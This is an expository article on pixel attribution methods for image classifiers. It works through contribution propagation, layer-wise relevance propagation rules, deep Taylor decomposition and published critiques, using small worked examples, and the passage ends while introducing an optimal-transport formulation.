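# Tracing an Image Classifier's Decision Back to the Pixels: Methods, Tests and Limits

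## What a layered image classifier computes and what it means to explain one decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the network labels a large stock of example pictures correctly, so no engineer writes them by hand. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, has 11,689,512 of these numbers (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

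Pixel attribution is an attempt to recover part of the reason for a decision, which nobody can read directly from eleven million numbers. An attribution method takes one picture and one output of the network and gives every pixel, or every region, a number for its share in that output. The numbers form a heat map when drawn as colours over the picture. Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* that the same thing has several other names, including saliency map, sensitivity map and feature attribution.

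The practical reasons for explaining individual classifications have changed little since *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) set them out. A wrong classification in medical diagnosis or finance has serious consequences, so people want to see the evidence for each one. A network can also score well on a dataset because of accidental correlations in it, and accuracy measured on the same dataset will not reveal this.

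### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers.

The first layer of a convolutional network runs filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of weights, say three by three. The network places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Suppose the bias is 0 and the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. On an evenly lit patch the sum is 0. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, it is 3. So this filter responds to vertical edges. The network slides the same filter across the whole image and records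 the result at each position in a new grid called a feature map. Engineers used to design such edge filters by hand, and Birchfield points out that first-layer filters in trained networks often end up looking much like them.

A three-by-three filter on a colour image uses the same 27 weights and one bias at every position, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the image's size, and a pattern learned in one corner can also be detected in the others. Each layer has many filters, which take all the feature maps from the previous layer as input. Filters in later layers can therefore respond to combinations of edges, and then to combinations of those combinations.

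A function called ReLU sits between one set of filters and the next, passing positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. Without it, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Birchfield shows the difference on a toy problem with points from a ring and a disk that no straight line can separate. A single weighted sum classified 50% of the points correctly, no better than chance, while a network with one intermediate layer of four ReLU units classified 100% correctly.

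The remaining operation is pooling. Max pooling divides a feature map into small windows, typically two by two, and keeps only the largest value in each. This halves the height and width and makes the output depend less on a pattern's exact position. Designers usually follow it with a layer of more filters, so the network loses detail about position but gains detail about content. The networks of Landecker and colleagues end by taking each learned pattern's maximum over all positions and scales. The result is a list of how strongly each pattern occurred anywhere in the picture, so a heat map has to recover where the patterns were.

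The network then computes a weighted sum of these final features for each class. This sum is the class score, or logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The classifier's last step computes a score as a weighted sum of features, but a feature is generally not a sum of separate effects of the pixels. If it were, each pixel's contribution to the score could be read from its own term. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where each pixel is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 when both pixels are on and 0 otherwise. No function of x1 plus a function of x2 can produce this, because turning on either pixel alone has no effect, so their separate effects would add up to 0. The 1 comes from the two pixels jointly, and any division of it between them follows a rule that someone has chosen. Much of the disagreement among attribution methods comes from differences in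 this rule.

### One decision, as against the general rule

Older techniques for looking inside neural networks described a model's overall behavior. Rule extraction, for instance, derives general rules from a network's weights, and feature selection finds the inputs that matter on average across a training set. Neither explains an individual decision. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) shows why that matters, using a classifier trained on flower measurements to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, *setosa* and *virginica*. Petal length and width mattered most, but the classifier labeled *setosa* flowers "not *versicolor*" because their petals were smaller, and gave *virginica* flowers the same label because their petals were larger. Averaging over the two groups can cancel out these opposite effects.

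Attribution is about a single input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, represent a heat map as a set of values, one for each pixel, computed from the image and the function being explained. They also warn that a map that neatly outlines the object is not necessarily a good explanation. For a handwritten 3, a useful map highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. Highlighting the whole digit does not help, because most of its strokes would also fit an 8 or a 9.

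### Sensitivity and contribution

There are two quite different things that "this pixel mattered" can mean, and Landecker and colleagues separate them with an example simple enough to do in one's head. Let the score be

f = 2·x1 + 2·x2.

The input (3, −1) gives 6 − 2 = 4. The input (−1, 3) gives −2 + 6 = 4.

Sensitivity is how much the score would change if an input changed a little. The gradient measures this as a list of slopes, one for each input. Contribution is how much of the score came from each input. Here the slopes are (2, 2) in both cases, but the contributions to the score of 4 are (6, −2) in one and (−2, 6) in the other.

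Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient view of individual decisions, defining the explanation of a two-class decision as the gradient of the positive class's probability at the point in question. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. Landecker and colleagues took the contribution view from Poulin and colleagues, who developed it in 2006 for additive classifiers. The score of an additive classifier is a sum of one term per input, and each input's contribution is its term. Landecker and colleagues designed their method, contribution propagation, to extend this idea to layered networks, where the pixels have no such terms.

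Samek and colleagues hold that gradients do not, strictly speaking, explain a decision. Gradients show what change would make an image more or less of a car, whereas the question was what in the image is evidence for a car. That seems right for the question as they put it, but sensitivity is still useful to someone who plans to change the input. Baehrens and colleagues had drug discovery in mind, where chemists decide how to modify a compound and need to know how a change would affect the prediction. Readers go wrong when they mistake a map of sensitivity for a map of evidence, or the reverse.

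### Conservation and the baseline

In the linear example, the contributions add up to the score: 6 − 2 = 4. This property is conservation, which many papers call completeness. A heat map with this property divides the whole score among the pixels and adds nothing to it.

Conservation alone does not make an allocation correct. The split (4, 0) also adds up to 4. The slopes (2, 2) do too, but only by coincidence, since they still add up to 4 on the input (3, 1), where the score is 8.

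If we add a bias of 1 to the example, so that f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1, the input (3, −1) scores 5, but the terms for x1 and x2 still add up to 4. The remaining 1 is the function's score for (0, 0). The contributions therefore account for the difference between the score of this input and the score of a reference input, called the baseline. In general, the values should add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the nearest thing the field has to a common target. When the baseline scores zero, this is the same as the version of conservation in which the values add up to f(x).

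The choice of baseline can change how much credit each input gets. Sarpong and Commey use the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), where it equals 1. With the baseline (0, 0), both inputs have changed and the function stays at 0 unless both do, so a method that treats them alike gives each half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so it gets all the credit. Both results are correct because they explain changes from different starting points.

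### Choices that come before any method

Anyone who makes a heat map has settled several matters before the method starts, often without noticing.

The baseline is the hardest of them for images, because someone must decide what an absent pixel looks like. Black is the usual default, but a black pixel has the value 0, so in a linear model its contribution is 0 whatever its weight. If the handwritten 3 is white on black, the gap on its left that helps identify it would get no credit. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or an average one. However, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of black, noisy, blurred and maximally distant baselines in which none came out as the best. A black or grey patch looks empty to people but may well carry information for a network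 trained on photographs, so *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues for choosing the baseline to suit the model. Even an input that yields almost no evidence for any class may represent absence poorly. In medical scans, a black image does not represent a healthy organ, so *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends comparing the patient's image with a clinically normal version of itself.

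An explanation also depends on which class it is about. A network with a thousand categories computes a thousand scores, and each has its own heat map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes the question "why this class?" from "why this class rather than that one?" If fur raises the scores for husky and wolf equally, it is part of the answer to "why husky?" but not to "why husky rather than wolf?"

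Closely tied to this is whether to explain the score or the probability. Most classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of class c = e^(score of c) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, scores of 5 and 3 give the favourite a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of 105 and 103. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that two networks that give the same probabilities for every image can have very different score-based heat maps. For example, adding ten times the value of some pixel to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the slope of each score with respect to that pixel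 by 10.

Most work on attribution explains the class score, but Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining the probability. They make an exception when the network is nearly certain. The probability is then close to 1 and barely changes, so its gradient is close to zero, and methods that depend on the gradient at that one point may do better with scores. Their formula for the slope of a probability takes the pixel's effect on the chosen class score, subtracts its average effect on all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, and multiplies the result by the probability of the chosen class. A map of the probability therefore compares the chosen class with the others, which can matter a good deal in practice. When *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) reran such a comparison, the maps made from scores looked much alike for the most probable class and the runner-up,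 differing mostly in intensity.

Finally, the numbers are drawn as a map, which may use one colour for evidence for the class and another for evidence against it, or may show only absolute values. Taking absolute values turns (6, −2) into (6, 2), which adds up to 8 and makes the second input look as if it supported the class. Some methods drop the sign by definition, for example by giving each pixel the largest absolute slope among its three colour values. Others give one value to a whole region, and Sarpong and Commey caution that pixel maps and region maps are not directly comparable. They ask researchers to report these choices, along with the class, the output and the baseline.

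### A two-pixel network

A case small enough to check by hand makes the differences between methods visible. Take a network with two input pixels, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and two hidden units, each a weighted sum followed by ReLU:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1

score = h1 + 2·h2 = 3 + 2 = 5

The network has no biases or pooling. The input (0, 0) scores 0, so with that baseline a heat map that satisfies conservation must give the two pixels values that sum to exactly 5. Pixel x1 increases both hidden units, while x2 increases h1 and decreases h2. The score counts h2 twice.

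## Passing credit down node by node: contribution propagation

Contribution propagation starts from the terms of the weighted sum in a network's last step and passes the credit down to the pixels by repeating one small calculation at every node.

When Landecker and colleagues introduced contribution propagation in 2013, the main alternative to gradients was to ignore the classifier's internals, change its inputs and observe the effect on the output. The number of possible changes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so such a method can test only a sample of them, and the explanation depends partly on the sample. Contribution propagation avoids this by using the network's internal structure, in which each node does something simple even though the network as a whole may be too complicated to interpret.

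### A network of templates and maxima

Landecker and colleagues worked with HMAX, a type of network modelled on the visual cortex. It alternates template layers with maximum layers. A node in a template layer compares its inputs with a stored pattern. If X is the list of inputs and P the pattern, its output is

exp(−β·‖X − P‖²),

where ‖X − P‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and β sets how fast the output falls as the differences grow. A perfect match gives 1 and a very poor one gives almost 0. Mathematicians call this a radial basis function. A node in a maximum layer outputs the largest of its inputs, as in max pooling.

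The network took a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels and had two template layers and two maximum layers. The lower template layer compared patches of 11 by 11 pixels with edge patterns at eight orientations and four scales. The maximum layer above it kept the best match in each small neighbourhood. Each node in the upper template layer took a 7-by-7 block of these results at each of the eight orientations, or 392 inputs in total. This layer's templates were copies of blocks taken from training images, a procedure called imprinting.

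The features were the outputs of the final maximum layer, one best match for each template. A linear support vector machine combined them into a single score, using a weighted sum whose weights keep the two classes as far apart as possible. A positive score meant one class and a negative score the other.

### How the credit moves down

The calculation starts with the features, each of which contributes its value times its weight in the support vector machine. For example, a template with a best match of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5 contributes 2. A feature with a negative weight contributes evidence for the other class. Landecker and colleagues set the bias to zero, so the contributions add up exactly to the score.

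From there the method needs a rule for going down one layer. Call the nodes that supply a node's inputs its children, and the nodes that use its output its parents. The contribution of node i is

C(i) = sum over its parents j of share(i, j) × C(j).

A node is important if it is important to its parents and they are important to the score. The shares lie between 0 and 1, and the shares of all of a parent's children add up to 1.

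The share depends on what the parent computes. If the parent takes a maximum, the child with the largest value gets a share of 1 and the others get 0. Children that tie for the largest value split the credit equally. If the parent is a template node, each child's share depends on how closely it matches its own entry in the template:

share(i, j) = exp(−β(X_i − P_i)²) / (sum over all children k of exp(−β(X_k − P_k)²)).

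Suppose a template node has β = 5 and two children, whose values differ from their template entries by 0.1 and 0.5. The numerators are exp(−5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.951 and exp(−5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.287. They add up to 1.238, so the shares are about 0.77 and 0.23. If the node contributed 2 to the score, the children receive 1.54 and 0.46. A child with several parents adds up what it receives from each of them. The algorithm repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

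It is easy to see why the total never changes. The contributions in one layer add up to

sum over i of C(i) = sum over j of [C(j) × sum over i of share(i, j)] = sum over j of C(j),

because the shares in the inner sum add up to 1. Each layer therefore has the same total as the one above it, and the pixels' contributions add up to the score.

Any other shares that add up to 1 would also conserve the total. Even a map that divides the score equally among all the pixels of every image conserves it, as Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017). The justification for contribution propagation therefore has to come from the two share formulas.

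### How good are the shares?

The formula for maximum nodes is reasonable, since a small change in a smaller input has no effect on the output, but it can make credit shift abruptly. With inputs of 0.80 and 0.79, the first gets all the credit, and a tiny change in the picture can shift it all to the second. For pooling layers, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) relays a recommendation to divide the credit in proportion to the inputs. The two would then get about 0.503 and 0.497 of the credit, and the heat map would change smoothly with the image.

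The template formula is harder to defend. In the worked example, the node's output would have been 0.95 if the second child had matched perfectly, but that child's poor match reduced it to 0.27. The child still received 23% of the credit, with the same sign as the child that matched well. Shares cannot be negative, so the signs in the heat map come only from the weights of the support vector machine, and a pixel that worsens the match with a chair template is credited as evidence for a chair.

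The shares also have to add up to 1 however bad the match is. If both children differ from their template entries by 1, the node's output is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and each child still gets half the credit. This does little harm in the upper template layer, because a feature's contribution includes its value, so a poor match leaves hardly any credit to divide. The lower layer is not protected in this way, because a template in the upper layer can have an entry close to zero, meaning "no edge of this orientation here". An input close to zero matches that entry well and gets a good share of the credit, which the method then divides among the pixels according to how well each fits the absent edge.

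Rescaling causes a further problem. Landecker and colleagues rescaled the inputs and the template of each upper-layer node to length 1. None of these numbers is negative, so the squared differences over all 392 inputs can add up to at most 2, an average of about 0.005. With β = 5, a child with that average squared difference has a numerator of about 0.97, against 1 for a perfect match, so most children get nearly the same share, roughly 1/392. At this layer the method identifies the block of the image, about 43 pixels wide, that matched the template, but gives very little information about which part of the block was responsible.

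### Corners, chairs and dalmatians

The first experiment was an artificial task with a known answer. Landecker and colleagues trained the network to tell an L from an inverted L, using ten images of each. They placed the shapes at random, rotated them by up to five degrees and added noise to the background. The network had only two templates, one for the corner of each shape. Each test image contained nine different shapes in a three-by-three grid, including one L and one inverted L, so neither class was correct.

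The test images all scored close to zero. The heat map was red, for the positive class, around the L and blue around the inverted L, and the two roughly balanced, which explained the low scores. The authors took this as evidence that the method was correct.

The experiment is fairly weak evidence for the share formulas. Two templates give two features, and each feature leads back to a single best-matching position unless there is a tie, so all the credit had to end up in two patches of the image. Splitting the credit equally instead of using the formulas would have coloured the same two patches. The experiment does confirm that the network found the right corners and that the algorithm traced the credit back to them.

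For the second experiment, the team used photographs of chairs and dalmatians from Caltech101, a widely used collection of object images. They randomly split the 60 images in each category into 30 for training and 30 for testing, and repeated this ten times. The network imprinted 1,000 templates from random places in the training images. It classified 94% of the test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A version with a bias reached 93%, so leaving the bias out did not reduce accuracy.

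In many of the heat maps, the credit lay on the dog or the chair, but in others most of it lay on the background, even though the network gave the correct answer. One dalmatian's background looked much like its coat, which makes the mistake understandable. For one of the chairs, it was unclear why the background counted as evidence of a chair. Visual inspection of the 60 test images found 5 in which the background seemed to contribute more than the object.

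That count shows that such cases occurred, but it is a poor estimate of how common they are, because the paper had no definition of a "surprising" classification and relied on visual judgement. The finding is plausible even without the heat maps, because templates copied from random places in photographs will include pieces of background, and the support vector machine can use any that happen to separate the classes. The paper lacks a direct check, such as replacing the background and classifying the picture again. Without one, a red background in the map could reflect the network's behaviour or a fault in the shares.

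Another test used a picture edited to contain both a dalmatian and a chair. The network classified it as a dalmatian, and the heat map was deep blue on the dog, with weaker yellow and light red on the side with the chair. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the score was negative and conservation means that negative contributions must outweigh positive ones in any picture with a negative score. The informative part is the placement of the colors, with blue on the dog and red near the chair.

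### Negative shares and a proof for linear networks

Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, a doctoral dissertation, dropped the requirement that shares lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a node's output V is a sum of one term for each child, V = f1(U1) + f2(U2) + …. The share of child i is now simply its term divided by the total:

share = f_i(U_i) / V.

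The shares still add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. But a child that lowers the output gets a negative share, and another child's share can be more than 1.

The two-pixel network shows the difference. Its score of 5 consists of 3 from h1 and 2 from 2·h2. Both hidden units have positive sums, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the new formula applies directly. In h1 = 1 + 2 = 3, the shares of x1 and x2 are 1/3 and 2/3. In h2 = 2 − 1 = 1, they are 2 and −1. The contributions are

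x1: 1/3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 5

x2: 2/3 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 0

The heat map is (5, 0). Pixel x2 gets 0 because it adds 2 through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2. Under the 2013 limits, x2 could not receive negative credit from h2. If h1's credit were divided the same way, x2 would get at least 2 and x1 at most 3.

Landecker also tried to prove that the explanations are trustworthy, meaning that they reflect the network's actual logic and do not invent one. This is awkward to prove, because it seems to require knowing the network's logic beforehand. The solution was to use a case in which everyone does know it. If every node computes a weighted sum, the entire network collapses into a single weighted sum of its inputs, whose contributions are simply its terms. Landecker proved that contribution propagation, carried out layer by layer on the deep version, always gives these same terms. The two-pixel network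 behaves this way as long as both ReLUs are on:

(x1 + x2) + 2·(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 5·x1.

With x1 = 1, the terms are 5 for x1 and 0 for x2, as before.

A weakness of the new formula is that it divides by V, which can be zero. This does no harm in a linear network, because the node's own contribution is V times some number, so V cancels when the method multiplies that contribution by the share. Landecker used this simplified form in practice. For additive networks in general, the dissertation leaves the division by zero as an unresolved shortcoming.

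The proof does not extend to those networks either. Landecker describes the problem as "not a lack of proof, but rather a lack of theorem statement". A nonlinear network cannot be reduced to a single sum, so there is no agreed answer to compare the explanation with. The guarantee therefore does not cover the networks in which layers become useful. Template nodes are not even additive. Landecker kept the 2013 formula for them as an approximation and acknowledged that it lies outside the guarantees, though the total is still correct.

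Landecker tested the method on a simpler network of weighted sums and maxima, trained to tell ∨ from ∧ with 20 images of each. On test images that contained both shapes and some others, the heat map was red on the ∨, blue on the ∧ and grey everywhere else. However, the colour within each shape was patchy. Some nodes feed more parents than others and so have more chances to receive credit, while nodes that lose a local maximum receive none. A bright spot can therefore partly reflect how the layers overlap, so fine detail in such a map needs careful interpretation.

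### Blurred backgrounds

The dissertation's best-known result comes from AnimalDB, a set of 1,200 photographs, half of which contain an animal. HMAX owed some of its reputation to this dataset, on which it had done about as well as people who saw each image only very briefly. Its developers took this as evidence that it works like the primate visual cortex. Landecker's version reached about 78% accuracy, close to the earlier version's 80%.

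In the heat maps for correctly classified animal pictures, the strongest evidence was sometimes on the animal and sometimes in the background. Landecker looked at the photographs again and noticed that many of those with animals had blurred backgrounds, whereas those without animals tended to be sharp all over. The pictures were taken by professional photographers, who often show an animal in focus against a blurred background. If the network relied on blur, its similar accuracy is much weaker evidence that it recognises animals as people do.

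The heat map helped here by drawing attention to the background, and a person looking at the data then came up with an explanation. That explanation is still a hypothesis, because the dissertation reports no test in which someone blurred a picture without an animal, or sharpened one with an animal, to see whether the classifier's answer changed.

Later retellings are less cautious. Melanie Mitchell, who supervised the dissertation and co-authored the 2013 paper, included the story in a popular book on AI. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* (2019), says the network put pictures with blurry backgrounds in the animal category instead of recognising animals. Landecker's heat maps do not support such a general claim, because in some of them the animal itself received most of the credit.

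### What later methods kept

Convolutional networks trained end to end soon replaced HMAX, and few people now need to explain a radial basis node. The idea of working backwards and dividing each node's credit among its inputs lasted much longer. Landecker had suggested applying it to the new convolutional networks, which consist largely of weighted sums and maxima. Layer-wise relevance propagation is the best-known method that does this.

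Accounts differ a little on how contribution propagation and layer-wise relevance propagation are related. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls layer-wise relevance propagation an extension of contribution propagation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* credits Landecker and colleagues with proposing the propagation approach, and says Bach and colleagues also introduced it, for convolutional networks. The formulas are close. The basic rule that Sarpong and Commey give for layer-wise relevance propagation divides a node's credit among its inputs in proportion to each input times its weight. For a weighted sum without a bias, this gives the same shares as Landecker's 2014 formula.

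Researchers have since disagreed mostly about how to set the shares. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a propagation rule as a way of splitting each node's relevance among the nodes that feed it. The split follows a set of positive or negative reference amounts taken from the network's calculation on the image, and the paper proves that choosing a rule means choosing these amounts.

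## Relevance rules for deep networks and altered backward passes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score down node by node, as contribution propagation does. The share a node receives is its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined LRP by constraints instead of a single formula. The main constraint, conservation, requires each node to pass on exactly as much relevance as it received.

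Bach and colleagues warned that many divisions satisfy these constraints and some are not meaningful. Take the linear score 2·x1 + 2·x2 at (3, −1), whose terms are 6 and −2. Dividing the score of 4 in proportion to the absolute values of the terms gives (3, 1). These values add up to 4, but the second input appears to support the decision, although its term lowered the score.

### Four rules

The basic rule divides a node's relevance in proportion to each input's weighted activation, meaning the input's value times the weight of its connection. If a_i is the value of input i, w_ik its weight in node k, and R_k the node's relevance, then input i receives

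a_i·w_ik / (sum over all inputs h of a_h·w_hk) × R_k.

In the two-pixel network, the basic rule gives the same result as Landecker's 2014 formula. h1 passes on 1 and 2, and h2 passes on 4 and −2, so the heat map is (5, 0). In networks of ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule also gives the same map as gradient times input, a method that multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel.

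Negative relevance lets a map show evidence against a class. Bach and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and asked why an image of a 2 scored low as a 6. The lower part of the digit had positive relevance, since a 6 has similar strokes there. The arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, had strongly negative relevance.

The basic rule becomes unstable when a node's positive and negative terms nearly cancel. A node with terms of 10 and −9.99 outputs 0.01, so its shares are 1,000 and −999 times its relevance. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, which absorbs some of the relevance. With an exaggerated ε of 1, h2 would pass on 2 and −1 instead of 4 and −2, losing half its relevance, while h1 would lose only a quarter. Weakly activated nodes therefore contribute less to the map, which reduces noise, but relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

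The αβ rule treats positive and negative terms separately. It divides α times the node's relevance among the inputs with positive terms, and −β times the relevance among those with negative terms. Later papers require α − β = 1, so that the total relevance stays the same. (Bach and colleagues wrote α + β = 1, with the opposite sign for β.) With α = 1 and β = 0, inputs with negative terms get nothing. Node h2 then passes its whole relevance of 2 to x1, while h1 still passes 1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The heat map is therefore (3, 2).

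The γ rule, added later, lies between these. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ and then applies the basic rule. With γ = 1, the terms of h2 become 4 and −1, so its shares are 4/3 and −1/3. A very large γ gives the same result as α = 1, β = 0.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

All three maps conserve the score, so we cannot use conservation to choose between them. Under the basic rule, x2's support through h1 and its effect on h2 cancel. The α = 1, β = 0 rule includes only the support.

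### Why the rule changes with depth

Practitioners usually combine several rules in one network. Samek, Arras and colleagues, writing as LRP's developers, explain in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the basic rule follows the network's gradient closely, and that in a deep network the gradient varies so erratically from point to point that the map becomes noisy. They therefore use the basic rule only in the layers nearest the output, where they find that the ε rule also works well.

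In the convolutional layers below, many nonlinear steps are stacked, so it is hard to identify each pixel's separate positive or negative effect. Samek, Arras and colleagues prefer to assign relevance to groups of pixels. They use the γ or αβ rule in these layers because favouring positive terms achieves this grouping. At a max-pooling node, the largest input receives all the relevance.

The first layer needs its own rule because the basic rule never gives a black pixel any relevance. One alternative measures each pixel from the lowest possible value if its weight is positive and from the highest if its weight is negative. A black pixel with a negative weight can then receive positive relevance, because a bright pixel in its place would have lowered the node's output. This helps with cases like the gap on the left of a handwritten 3.

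These engineering reasons are sensible, but they leave the user many choices, and the small network shows how much those choices can matter.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues tried to give the rules a firmer theoretical basis with deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point as its value there plus one term for each input, which is the slope for that input times the input's distance from the point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called a root point, these terms divide the function's value among the inputs.

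A single expansion of the whole network works badly. Good root points are hard to find, and the gradient is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate expansion at each node, where the function is just a weighted sum followed by ReLU. Node h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 has the value 1 at (1, 2). Its root points lie on the line where 2·x1 equals 0.5·x2, and each gives a different division:

- With the root (0, 0), the terms are 2·(1 − 0) = 2 and −0.5·(2 − 0) = −1, as in the basic rule.
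- With the root (0.5, 2), the terms are 2·(1 − 0.5) = 1 and −0.5·(2 − 2) = 0, as in the α = 1, β = 0 rule.

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a root point. Samek, Arras and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one can choose roots that suit the layer. For example, the inputs to a layer that follows a ReLU are never negative, so its root points should not be negative either. It also helps if the root is close to the actual input. For the input (1, 2), the point (0.5, 2) is closer than the origin.

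A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its slopes change at the borders between them. The Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. They also computed the roots for a small three-layer network with random weights. With the γ rule at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same slopes as the input, and no rule they tried reached the required 100%. One such network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the resulting errors are in trained classifiers.

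Their other main result depends on whether the roots vary with the input. If the roots stay constant when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is close to the noisy map it was meant to improve on. If the roots vary, their rate of change enters the relevance of the layer below. The theory doesn't restrict that rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any heat map.

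The derivation also treats a node's relevance as its output times a constant. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable approximation, because the factor treated as constant depends on the layer's activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the approximation can hold only within one linear region. Their criticism seems right when applied to the theory's strongest claim, that it makes LRP trustworthy, because a theory that can justify every map gives no reason to trust a particular one. The theory can still be a useful way to design rules, but the maps they produce then need to be tested in other ways.

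### Maps that barely depend on the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had already run one such test in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that the rules that use only positive terms produce heat maps nearly independent of the network's later layers, which determine the class.

A network with two nodes in every layer shows why. Suppose the left node always sends 60% of its relevance to the left node below and 40% to the right one, while the right node sends 30% left and 70% right. The class being explained affects the map only through where the relevance starts, so compare one explanation that starts with all of it on the left and another that starts with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left node holds 60% of the relevance in the first explanation and 30% in the second. After two layers the figures are 48% and 39%, and after three they are 44.4% and 41.7%. The difference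 shrinks to 30% of its previous size at each layer, so the starting point soon hardly matters.

Negative shares can prevent this. If the left node's shares were 2 and −1 and the right node's were −1 and 2, the difference would triple at each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved the general result, under mild conditions, for long chains of layers with no negative shares. Convolutional filters slow the process because they mix only neighbouring positions.

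The team tested the effect on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the α = 1, β = 0 rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

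They also replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers and propagated each set down through the network. With every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the two results became nearly parallel, in most cases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 adds some negative relevance, but not enough to stop the convergence.

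Arras, Osman and Samek defended LRP in 2022. They reported that the α = 1, β = 0 rule was particularly good at picking out the right object when a network answered questions about computer-generated scenes. They also suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with a very large number of layers, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, which found it even in a six-layer network.

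Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the question-answering experiment and compared 1,000 heat maps. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question left the map looking the same. The network combines the question with the image features partway through, so the question affects the activations through which relevance passes. The map can therefore highlight the object that the question is about without reflecting how the final layers produce "cube" rather than "sphere".

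The other solution is to use the basic rule in the final dense layers, where every node takes input from all the nodes in the layer below, and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that this mixture makes the maps depend on the class again. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the maps of VGG-16 then change with the class, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in coarse areas, while the fine detail inside each area stays the same. The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. The last layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, where even small filters soon mix information from the whole image.

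A user who only wants to know roughly where the evidence is may not mind. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, in which local features predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) goes further and proposes reading such maps as a picture of the input information that the network used. This gives up the original aim of dividing a class score among the pixels.

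### Rules from optimal transport

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri gave LRP a different mathematical basis, optimal transport, in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one place to another while minimizing a chosen function. Here the quantity is relevance, which flows from the class score to the pixels, and every node must pass on what it receives. The function is relative entropy, which measures how far the proportions of the flow at each node differ from a set of reference proportions.

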